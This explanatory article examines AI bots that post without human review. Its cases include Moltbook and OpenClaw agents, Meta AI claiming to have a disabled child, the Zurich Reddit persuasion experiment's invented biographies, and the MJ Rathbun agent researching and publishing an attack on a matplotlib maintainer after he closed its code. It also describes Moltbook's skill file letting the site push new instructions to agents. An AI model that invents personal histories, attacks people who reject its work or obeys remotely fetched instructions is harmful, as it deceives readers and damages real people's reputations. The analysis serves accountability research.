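# Risks of AI bots that post in public without human review

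## What an unattended posting bot is

An unattended posting bot is an account on a public website for which a language model writes posts and software publishes them before anyone reads them. The simplest are hobby projects, such as a script that asks a model for a joke every morning and posts the answer on a social network. The largest, such as xAI's Grok account on the social network X, reply to members of the public all day. In early 2026, many individuals began running such bots through OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own from the owner's computer. Many of these bots post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Any of these bots can publish a false or damaging statement about a living person, a news event or itself before anyone has a chance to stop it.

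Each bot has an operator, a model provider and a platform. The operator sets up the bot, holds its account and can stop it. The model provider made the language model, and the platform is the site where the posts appear. With Grok, one corporate group fills all three roles. The owner of an OpenClaw agent usually rents the model from one company and has the agent post on another company's site.

### The parts of a posting bot

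A bot starts running when a timer goes off or when something happens on the platform, such as a reply to one of its posts. The bot's software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. The context contains standing instructions, other people's posts, and often the bot's own earlier posts. The model has no other information about the situation. If it is replying to a joke and the context leaves out the thread that makes the joke clear, the model may well reply seriously.

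The persona file contains the standing instructions that tell the model who it is and how to behave. OpenClaw stores it in a document called SOUL.md and places it at the start of the context. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) prints the default version, which opens "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It then tells the model, in ordinary English, to have opinions, skip filler phrases and keep private things private.

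Next, the model writes the post. Some operators have it produce several drafts, then pick one using a rule, a second model or random selection. Others use the first draft. The post may then go through a filter, an automatic check that can block it or hold it for a person to review.

The last part is the account credentials. For most bots, this is a token, a long string of characters that the software sends with each post to prove that it may write under the account's name. Anyone who copies the token can post as the bot. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found 1.5 million such tokens exposed in a misconfigured Moltbook database. While they were exposed, a post under an agent's name was weak evidence that the agent had written it.

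### What the language model does

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software running the model picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the post is complete. Because the pick is usually partly random, the same context can yield a harmless post on one run and a bad one on the next, so an operator who tests a bot twenty times sees only a sample of the posts it could write.

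Developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The base model continues whatever text it is given. Given the start of a furious forum thread, it will probably write another furious comment. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. To make an assistant model, developers train the base model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it reliably plays one helpful character who replies to a user. The assistant model still continues text, but the extra training has changed which continuations are likely.

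An operator using a base model has to supply a context in which the wanted post is the natural next item, such as a page of earlier posts in the account's style, while an assistant model will follow written instructions. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, name Claude, GPT and Gemini, all families of assistant models, as typical models behind Moltbook agents. The character these models are trained to have seems to affect how agents describe themselves. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined more than 100,000 agent profiles and found that 18.3% of agents described themselves as helpers or assistants, though the default persona file, which uses the word "assistant", may explain part of that.

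### One cycle on Moltbook

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It was first called ClawdBot, became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and became OpenClaw three days later (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, 2026). A second major version, released in 2026, changed memory, automations and security, among other things, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). The program runs continuously on the owner's machine. Its three main components are a gateway that manages connections and tools, text files called "skills" that explain how to do particular jobs, and a scheduler called the heartbeat that starts the model at intervals.

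Moltbook is a discussion site that looks like Reddit, but only AI agents can post, comment and vote, while humans may only watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Within 72 hours of the launch, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz traced them to about 17,000 human owners, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, so activity is a better measure of the site's size than registrations. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, count about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments between them.

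An owner enrols an agent by sending it a link to a skill file on Moltbook's server. The agent follows the file's instructions to register an account, then sends back a link that the owner uses to claim the account. The file also contains an instruction to add an entry to the agent's own timed checklist, which has it fetch another file from moltbook.com and follow it. Within days of the launch, Willison (2026) warned in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that whoever controls the site, or breaks into it, can send new instructions to every agent that has installed the skill.

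From then on, a timer starts each run. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. Each time, the scheduler sends the model a short message, where a user's message would normally go, with instructions to read the checklist and follow it strictly. If nothing needs doing, the model returns a fixed code and the software discards the reply. If the checklist file is missing, the run still goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

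Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, about 400 sessions each, and published the checklist they wrote for them. Every session went through the same steps:

1. Load the home page and reply to comments on the agent's own posts.
2. Fetch the 25 newest posts and find three of interest.
3. Comment on them.
4. Upvote posts and comments of interest.
5. Follow agents whose content the agent has upvoted several times.
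6. Write a new post, "if inspired".
7. Save the time of the visit to a file.

Then the run ends, and the model computes nothing until the next tick. Only text carries over to the next run, in the saved files and a record of earlier sessions. OpenClaw summarizes this record when it grows too long for the model to process.

Since 25 February 2026, Moltbook has hidden each new post until the agent solves an arithmetic problem written in garbled spelling. According to the study's checklist, the agent has five minutes to answer, and ten failures suspend the account. This puzzle is the only hurdle before publication. It tests whether the poster is a machine, and nobody looks at the post itself.

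Moltbook's instructions strongly affect how often agents post. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's files with its traffic. On 5 February the site shortened the check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes. New posts then surged and comments did not keep up, so the share of posts that drew any reply fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Around 1 March a rewritten checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts dropped by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to that line, but the whole file changed at once and they had only four days of data afterwards, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the line caused.

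The owner may not notice any of this. By default, OpenClaw doesn't message the owner after a timed run, and it has no quiet hours unless someone sets them. An agent can read a thread and reply in public at 4 a.m., and the owner's only record of it is a log.

### When a post counts as unattended

A post is unattended if no person has read it before it becomes public. The definition applies to individual posts, so one account can publish both attended and unattended posts. The operator's good intentions and the care that went into the persona file do not affect whether a post is unattended.

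Operators vary in how closely they attend to their bots. In pre-publication review, the strictest practice, a person reads and approves every post. Some operators instead hold each post for a set time, such as an hour, during which a person can veto it. The post is attended only if someone reads it in that time. Others read a sample after publication, and may then correct the bot, but by then readers have already seen the posts. Some operators read nothing. A high volume of posts pushes operators toward less review. Moltbook introduced a limit of 100 comments a day in its first week, and the agent that Wilson and colleagues left on default settings averaged 92 words per post or comment. At that length, an agent that reached the limit would produce about 9,000 words a day for its owner to approve.

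A bot's posts can be unattended even when its operator follows what it does. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* prints an anonymous, unverifiable statement from the operator of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer. The operator says they told the agent to keep a blog so that they "could just read what it was doing". Reading a blog the next day only samples posts that are already public, so each entry was unattended when it appeared. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator reportedly sent back short messages such as "respond how you want". The operator knew a reply was coming and allowed it, but had not read it, so the reply was unattended too. Even if the statement is untrue, the definition covers anyone who works this way. Posts are also unattended if an operator clicks "approve" on forty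 of them without opening them.

A bot is still unattended if a second model checks every draft. That model is a filter, and however good it is, no person has read the result. The same is true when a model checks itself. Wilson and colleagues instructed two of their agents to verify each action for accuracy and safety before taking it. Both remained unattended, and because the study measured the length and style of posts, it does not show whether the checks caught any errors. OpenClaw's default persona file has a milder instruction, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally," which leaves the model to decide when a person reviews its work. If a filter or model holds a post back and a person then reads and releases it, only that post is attended.

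A company may keep engineers on call around the clock. They can shorten the time to stop (the time between a bot's first bad post and someone halting it), but they do not review the post before it goes public.

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these cases they are looking at. Li and colleagues note that an agent's configuration files stay on the owner's machine, where Moltbook has no access to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* supposes that human involvement varies widely, from owners who say "Post about whatever you want" to owners who supply the text word for word. Posts supplied word for word fall outside the definition because a person wrote them. If the owner only names a topic, the model still writes the words, and the post is unattended unless the owner reads them first. The Shamblog cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of Moltbook activity came from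 humans posing as bots, and adds that the figure may include people who merely prompted their agents. The speed of the activity is evidence that humans did not type most of it. Astral Codex Ten makes that point about the comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a median of 55 seconds between a post and its first comment.

### How a public post differs from a private answer

Chatbots also give answers that no person has checked, and the same model may run both a chatbot and a posting bot, but the two have different readers. Someone in a private chat knows what they asked and can press for a better answer. Readers of a public post did not ask for it and usually cannot see the instructions that produced it, so they cannot tell whether a statement is a plain assertion or the product of a persona written to be sarcastic. The person the post describes may never learn that it exists.

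A public post also lasts, because search engines can index it and other people can copy it. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 Moltbook posts in 40 days through the site's public interface and put them online for download. If Moltbook deletes one of those posts, the downloadable copy remains.

Finally, the post appears under the account's name, and readers take it as a statement from the person or company behind that account. On Moltbook, an owner claims an agent by posting on X, which links the agent to the owner's X account. That account often reveals little about the owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71.1% of the linked X accounts had only the default picture and no description of their owner.

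## Sincere-sounding claims a bot makes about itself

Bots also make false statements about themselves. In April 2024, a parent asked a private Facebook group for New York City parents about gifted programs for a "2e" ("twice exceptional") child, meaning one who is both gifted and disabled. The top-ranked reply, which began "I have a child who is also 2e" and praised a particular public school, came from Meta AI, the chatbot of Facebook's parent company. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* verified that the comment was real. According to the Associated Press' *Meta's newest AI model beats some peers*, when group members challenged the chatbot, it apologized and said it was "just a large language model" without "experiences or children". The comments then disappeared.

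The comment about the child is a sincere-sounding claim, meaning a post that an ordinary reader, knowing only what is visible where it appears, would take as the account stating something it holds to be true. Such a claim needs only the surface properties of an assertion, the ones that let a competent speaker recognize it, such as being in the indicative mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion distinguishes these from deep properties, such as expressing a belief.

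A bot's sincere-sounding claim about itself may be true, or it may be false without being a lie. A liar believes one thing and says another, so calling a bot's post a lie assumes something about what goes on inside the machine. Discover Magazine's *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* calls the comment about the child a lie, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

Jokes, fiction and role-play fall outside the definition as long as readers can recognize them. "I have a child who is also 2e" is fiction when a model writes it in a requested short story about a mother choosing a school, but it is a sincere-sounding claim when a bot writes it in reply to a real parent's question. Role-play is harder to classify because the operator who wrote the persona file knows the bot is playing a role and readers may not, so a post the operator considers role-play can still sound sincere to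 them.

### The argument that a bot asserts nothing

One argument holds that a bot cannot mislead anyone in this way:

1. To assert something, a speaker must have beliefs.
2. A bot has no beliefs.
3. So a bot asserts nothing.
4. So a bot's posts cannot mislead readers in the way a person's false assertions do.

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives a version of the first three steps, though its case does not depend on them. Schlangen (2025), a linguist at the University of Potsdam, gives a parallel argument with personhood in place of belief, then reverses it: assertion requires personhood, language models assert, therefore language models are persons. Both versions are logically valid. Anyone who thinks models obviously assert things must either accept that models are persons or give up the premise that only persons assert. Schlangen concludes that chatbots produce only "loose talk".

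The first premise is too strong, since people assert things they do not believe whenever they lie. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give a weaker version, on which an asserter must at least be capable of believing or disbelieving what it says. Many theories also require intentions, especially the intention to make the hearer believe something. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two different conditions. The speaker's output must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it for errors. Butlin and Viebahn think some fine-tuned models may meet the first condition but that all of them fail the second, because a model has no interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They compare such models to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button, which responds to criticism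 without being punished. If they are right, the third step could hold even though the first premise fails.

Whether a bot has beliefs is partly an empirical question. Williams and Bayne cite a 2024 experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, finds nothing in chatbots' design that gives good reason to credit them with belief or intention. Tracking whether statements are true also does not show that a chatbot has beliefs about itself. *Chatbot apologies* raises the possibility that a chatbot could have beliefs about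 the world but no genuinely first-person ones.

Williams and Bayne place current chatbots in a broad category between asserting and not asserting, which they call "proto-assertion." Speakers in this category have some of the abilities that assertion needs and lack others. Their example is a toddler who replies "zoo!" when someone asks about the day, though they don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways. Marsili, another philosopher of language, similarly argues that machine output fits some conceptions of assertion better than others.

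The fourth step fails whichever of these views is right. A misprinted train timetable has no beliefs and asserts nothing, but passengers who trust it still miss the train. A parent who chose a school because of Meta AI's comment would have relied on an experience that nobody had. To mislead that parent, it is enough that the words have a reasonable reading that is false and that a company has put them where parents look for advice. On the linguistics blog Language Log, a commenter objected that the claim to have a child was no mistake, because the software was working as designed. Mark Liberman answered in the blog's *Yay Newfriend again* (2024) that the people at Meta had made the mistake by neither foreseeing such output nor taking steps to avoid it.

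When a bot makes a sincere-sounding claim about itself, perhaps its operator is the one asserting it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. In an example that Williams and Bayne take from the philosopher Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne object that a general chatbot has nobody in the father's position. A posting bot's operator might be in that position, because the operator holds the account and chose to let the bot publish. This case is closer to another of their examples, in which a police department endorses in advance whatever its automated system writes on traffic fines.

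Many hobby operators, however, have made no such endorsement. First-person claims also fit the proxy model badly. If Meta AI's comment that it had a child at school was an assertion by Meta, then Meta was claiming to have a child. It makes more sense to say that Meta published a false statement than that it made one about itself. Löhr (2025) objects more broadly, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, that treating chatbots as proxies still leaves nobody responsible for some of their speech.

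A fictionalist view, which Williams and Bayne also reject, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. The chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box in a children's game of firefighters. That may fairly describe someone who opens an app to chat with an invented character, but the parent on Facebook was asking about real schools and had not agreed to take part in make-believe.

### Four kinds of self-claim

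Bots' claims about themselves fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in how anyone could check them.

Readers can easily reject a human life story, such as Meta AI's claim that it had a child, once they know that a language model wrote it. Until then, they have little evidence to judge it by, since people in online groups rarely ask each other to prove that they are parents.

Agents on Moltbook often claim to have feelings or consciousness. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that announced a new name for itself and denied that its owner had picked it, "because I chose who to become". The owner can check who typed the name first, but can't determine from any log whether anything in the machine made a choice in the sense the post suggests.

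Bots also post about how they work or why they acted as they did. Examples include Meta AI's explanation that it was a language model, the shifting self-descriptions of Frank, a Tumblr bot, and the apology that the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun posted after attacking a programmer. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by continuing its context, so the explanation can be plausible but unrelated to what caused the earlier post. *Chatbot apologies* argues that a bot's apology is not genuine in any case, because the bot lacks the attitudes, and perhaps the social standing, that apologizing requires.

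The last kind of claim is about what a bot has done or promises to do. In a Boston-area Facebook group for swapping unwanted items, Meta AI offered a "gently used" Canon camera and a portable air conditioner "that I never ended up using", but Discover Magazine reports that neither existed. Such claims are often the easiest to check, because someone can ask to collect the camera, for example. On Moltbook, checking them usually requires the agent's owner. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes an owner whose agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place. The owner guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on the site were also made up, but had no data beyond that one agent.

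### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-documented set of invented life stories comes from a University of Zurich research team. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used AI-written comments to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of almost four million people. Members post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The team told nobody on the forum until the commenting was over.

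The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. It assigned each suitable post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model had guessed them from the person's posting history.
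- In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a model that it had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The system generated sixteen drafts, a model chose one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

Bots in an AI persuasion experiment on Reddit invented personal histories for themselves. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counts more than 1,700 comments and reprints several. One begins "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape" and then describes the abuser. Another offers views on racism "as a Black man", and a third cites work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators' public notice, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), adds a trauma counselor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign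 hospital. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator calls such statements "manifestly untrue".

The Zurich team reported in its summary that a researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, and it told the moderators the same. If so, someone read the bot's invented story of being a rape survivor and let it through, evidently because a false biography did not count as harmful. Review before posting catches a bot's false claims about itself only if the reviewer is looking for them. It is also hard to tell how thorough the check was, because the summary does not include the number of comments rejected and its six-step diagram of the system has no human step.

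The comments were persuasive. After the team dropped posts that users had later deleted, 478 remained. Comments won deltas 18% of the time in the personalized condition, 17% in the generic one and 9% in the community-aligned one, against about 3% for human commenters. The team did not compare comments with and without invented identities, so these figures do not show that the false biographies made the comments more persuasive. The team reports that no forum member said they suspected that AI had written the comments, although Reddit removed some accounts for breaking its terms of service.

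The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the team decided not to publish its results.

### Why models write such claims

The simplest explanation is that people wrote the training text and wrote about themselves in it. When a parent asks whether anyone has experience with a 2e child, nearly every useful answer from a person starts with the writer's own child. A model that continues text in likely ways will tend to start there too. *Chatbot apologies* argues more generally that a chatbot produces first-person pronouns only because its training text is full of them. The comment would have been a good one from a parent. In Newsday's version of the AP story, a group member who studies AI similarly observed that the chatbot could not distinguish a helpful answer from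 one that becomes insensitive or meaningless when a machine gives it.

The same mechanism explains the quick reversal. Once group members had objected, the context contained a complaint about a chatbot that claimed to have a child, which made an apology the likely continuation. The chatbot need not have discovered anything about itself between the two comments.

Zurich's community-aligned model had extra training on delta-winning comments, which presumably included many true personal stories. In all three conditions, the tournament may also have favored drafts with invented personal stories if the judging model rated vivid testimony highly, but the team did not report testing this.

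Persona files such as OpenClaw's, which has a line about "becoming someone", also encourage these claims directly. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) describes OpenClaw's identity file, which the agent fills in during its first conversation with its owner. The file records the agent's name, its tone, and whether it identifies as an AI or as something else. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook's skill file went further and suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". An agent that has done nothing that day can still write such a post, which may explain some of the invented anecdotes.

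An ordinary task can affect how an agent presents itself. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent that commented on another agent's post from an Islamic perspective after its owner had it set an Islamic prayer schedule. According to the blog, there is no evidence that the agent has a religion, and the effect will probably last only until the agent's context changes.

### Grok 4's searches for itself

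Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, also took claims about itself from the web. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation of two faults. When a user asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It then searched for what the company or its owner, Elon Musk, had said and aligned its answer with that.

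The surname fault can reinforce itself. Each time the model repeats the meme, users can post about it, and later searches then find more pages that connect Grok with the name. When Grok searches for Musk's views, a reader who asked for Grok's opinion may get Musk's instead, presented as the model's own conclusion.

That same month xAI changed the model's standing instructions. For questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, xAI wrote that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted", and that Grok should avoid searching and present "the identity you already know". xAI later added that this applies "even when asked". The new instructions also require Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. These changes address the search results but don't give the model a surname. Any identity it "already knows"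 must come from its training and its instructions, and if xAI trains later models on web text from after July 2025, that text will probably contain the meme.

### Identity talk on Moltbook

Bots have described themselves more on Moltbook than on any earlier site. Li, Ma and colleagues took 106,136 English-language posts from its first week, used software to group them by title into 150 clusters, and labeled the clusters by hand. The largest of their six themes was consciousness and identity, with 30.87% of posts, ahead of code infrastructure at 21.99% and token trading at 18.02%. Wieczorek found a similar tendency in 357 posts about science, where agents often discussed their own memory, learning and self-reflection.

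The share of consciousness content depends on how researchers measure it. Li's keyword search put it at 10.2% before the site's shutdown in early February and 4.0% afterward. Li, Ma and colleagues write of "existential anxiety" among the agents, but their emotion classifier rated 88.77% of the posts in that theme as neutral and 1.96% as fearful.

It is also uncertain how many of these posts agents wrote unprompted. Li tried to work this out from timing, since an agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in makes them uneven. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and counted a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li then traced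 six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, the joke religion Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and the earliest consciousness post came from an account with irregular timing.

This is suggestive, but the measure has weaknesses. Moltbook switched to more frequent check-ins on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days of data. An agent that posted at every check-in, with ten gaps of four hours followed by forty gaps of half an hour, would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced even if no person had touched it. Li also found no link between an account's timing and either its promotional content or its owner's profile, and so relied on the shutdown to validate the method. The site was down for 44 hours, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the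 first six hours, which fits the idea that closely managed agents returned first. But Li contradicts this elsewhere, explaining a rise in autonomous accounts over the next few days by supposing that timer-driven agents needed no new login and came back before the owners did.

Even when an owner stepped in, uneven timing doesn't show whether they dictated the post or only told the agent to write something.

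Brown reports more direct evidence about particular posts, found by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. One widely shared post, which proposed a private language for agents, may never have existed. Two others were traced back to people marketing AI messaging apps. Human involvement therefore explains some of the most famous posts, but nobody has a reliable figure for the share it explains across the site.

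### Labels and screenshots

Labeling the account as a bot is an obvious but partial remedy. Meta AI's comment carried an official label and was still the top-ranked answer to the parent's question. The label lets an attentive reader work out that the bot has no child. Labels help less with other claims, such as an offer of a camera the bot does not have or a false reason for something it did.

The label identifying a bot appears beside the post, so cropping a screenshot can remove it. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton, shared a screenshot of the Meta AI comment, which was striking because the bot's name was visible. Without the name, the comment would have looked like a parent recommending a school. A legal duty to disclose a bot has the same weakness if it covers only the account. A disclosure in the text, such as "I'm a bot and have no children", would survive more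 crops.

Moltbook labels every post as the work of an AI agent, so people who saw screenshots took the posts as evidence of what machines say to each other. The label was misleading on posts that a marketer wrote or prompted, and a forger can add it to an image of a post that never existed. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* quotes an agent's post that reads "The humans are screenshotting us". Someone who sees only a picture of that post cannot tell whether a model or a person wrote it.

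### Whether a self-claim could be true

Some claims bots make about themselves are true. Meta AI was right that it was a language model. Li, Ma and colleagues quote a Moltbook agent that wrote it had checked its scheduled tasks and found seven. An OpenClaw agent can easily do this, and its owner could check the claim against the log.

A bot's claims to have feelings or be conscious can't be checked against a record. A model trained on human writing would probably make such claims whether or not it had any experiences, so they are weak evidence that it does. Meta AI's statement that it has no experiences is also weak evidence that it has none, since a company can train a model to deny having them.

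## Claims about real people

A bot's false or unfair statements about real people harm those people, who sometimes don't know the statements exist. In the most fully documented case, from February 2026, the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Most of the public evidence comes from four posts on Shambaugh's blog and from the agent's own website. Shambaugh was the target, so he is not a neutral witness, but he put his data online and listed the evidence against his own view of what happened.

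### The refused code and the attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project keeps its code on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request", which a maintainer accepts or closes. According to The Shamblog, AI coding tools had brought a surge of poor proposals, so the maintainers required any new code to involve a human who understood the change.

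The agent opened its pull request on 10 February, in response to a listed task that offered a small gain in speed. Willison, linking to The Shamblog, noted that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for easy jobs that suit newcomers. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's website, describes a first attempt in which a script replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files, and the project's automatic tests failed almost immediately. The agent then narrowed the change to three places where the replacement was safe, and reported that the new code ran in 36% less time. Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the task was for human contributors.

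Rathbun's later post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), is a log of what followed, including the commands the agent ran. The agent fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile and searched for his past pull requests to matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted ones that improved speed, one of them by 25%. It then published a post about him on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. According to the log, all of this took about two hours. Under "Next Steps", the agent planned to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

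The attack, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. The agent wrote that its code had "threatened" Shambaugh, that he was protecting "his little fiefdom", and that he had refused the code out of prejudice and insecurity. It called him a hypocrite for getting his own 25% gain accepted while refusing its 36% gain. Shambaugh reports that the agent also looked up personal information about him elsewhere online and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

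### The agent's three days and the operator's part

Shambaugh later reconstructed the account's activity from GitHub's records, with help from a reader named Robert Lehmann. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack about eight hours in and an apology before the run ended, but the attack stayed online.

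The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They told Shambaugh that the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data from leaking, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. These precautions protected the operator's privacy but not the people the agent might write about.

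The operator had the agent set its own timed reminders to check for mentions, find projects and submit code. The operator also told it to keep a blog and to include its dealings on GitHub. That instruction may have mattered as much as anything in the persona file, because it made any rejection there a natural subject for a public post.

According to The Shamblog, when the agent reported a comment to its operator, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was therefore referring some matters to a person, who handed them back. After the attack drew complaints, the operator's only correction was to tell the agent "you should act more professional".

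The operator left the agent running for all six days and did not explain why. It kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences, though Shambaugh knows of no further attacks. He had written publicly about the affair by 12 February, but he could not stop the agent, and nobody who could had come forward. He eventually asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account then became inactive. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to him: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

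### An unremarkable persona file

The operator also published the agent's persona file, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The file contains instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. One entry includes the words "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to let humans or other AIs bully the agent.

Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes "jailbreaking", which means using elaborate prompts, such as layered role-play or strange strings of characters, to get past its safety training. This file instead describes a character in plain English, and the model played that character. Shambaugh also quotes the blogger Theahura, who was suspicious of the lines about being a god and about free speech but still called the configuration "very tame" because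 it contained no instruction to be malicious.

The file even contains a rule against what happened. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it prohibits the agent from being an asshole or leaking private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." A model could interpret its behavior as following that rule by treating the refusal as bullying and the attack as a defense. The published file also lacks the default version's instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt. One episode cannot show which of these lines mattered, if any. To find out, researchers would need to run experiments that change one part of a file at a time.

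The operator may not have written all of the agent's persona file, which in OpenClaw includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. This agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. As quoted in a Hacker News thread, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed, but guessed that the drift began on Moltbook. The file also contains an instruction to tell the user about any change, so either the agent ignored that instruction, the operator did not take in the message, or the operator wrote the lines and has forgotten or denied it.

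### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone instructing, reviewing or approving it. The pull request, the attack and the apology fell within the same 59-hour run and went through GitHub's command-line tool, which agents can easily use. The agent researched and wrote posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. Its posts have the usual marks of machine writing, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling errors. The statement also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that the operator used a word processor. Shambaugh adds that a troll would be unlikely to have apologized and stopped at one attack, and that an operator who was paying attention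 would probably have taken the post down.

Within that 75%, Shambaugh considers two explanations possible. The operator may have written a combative persona file and neglected the result. Misspelled lines such as "1st ammendment" support this because they look like a person's work. Or the agent may have edited the file over time until it became combative. The many lines that read like machine writing fit this explanation better. He suspects a mixture of the two.

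Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it under way and approved it. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to make a statement, and could have made up all of it, including the persona file. They could have messaged the agent at any point during the 59 hours. They may have wanted attention or possibly money, since someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely to have created it.

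The last 5% covers the possibility that a human posed as an AI and either wrote the attack or prompted a chatbot to write it in an ordinary session. No agent was known to have made such an attack before, and people were already pretending to be bots on Moltbook.

The evidence against a human typist is much stronger than the evidence against an order from the operator. Regular activity through three nights shows that software was running, but it gives little evidence about whether the operator sent the software a message on the first night, because Shambaugh has the agent's GitHub record and no log of its private instructions. The operator's denial is self-serving, and it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond," although the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. The agent commented that its operator had offered guidance only after the incident, but in the same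 comment it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it. The remaining evidence is the agent's conduct after the attack, which fits an absent operator somewhat better than a scheming one. The 75% estimate is a reasonable personal judgment, but other people could weigh the same facts and arrive at a lower figure.

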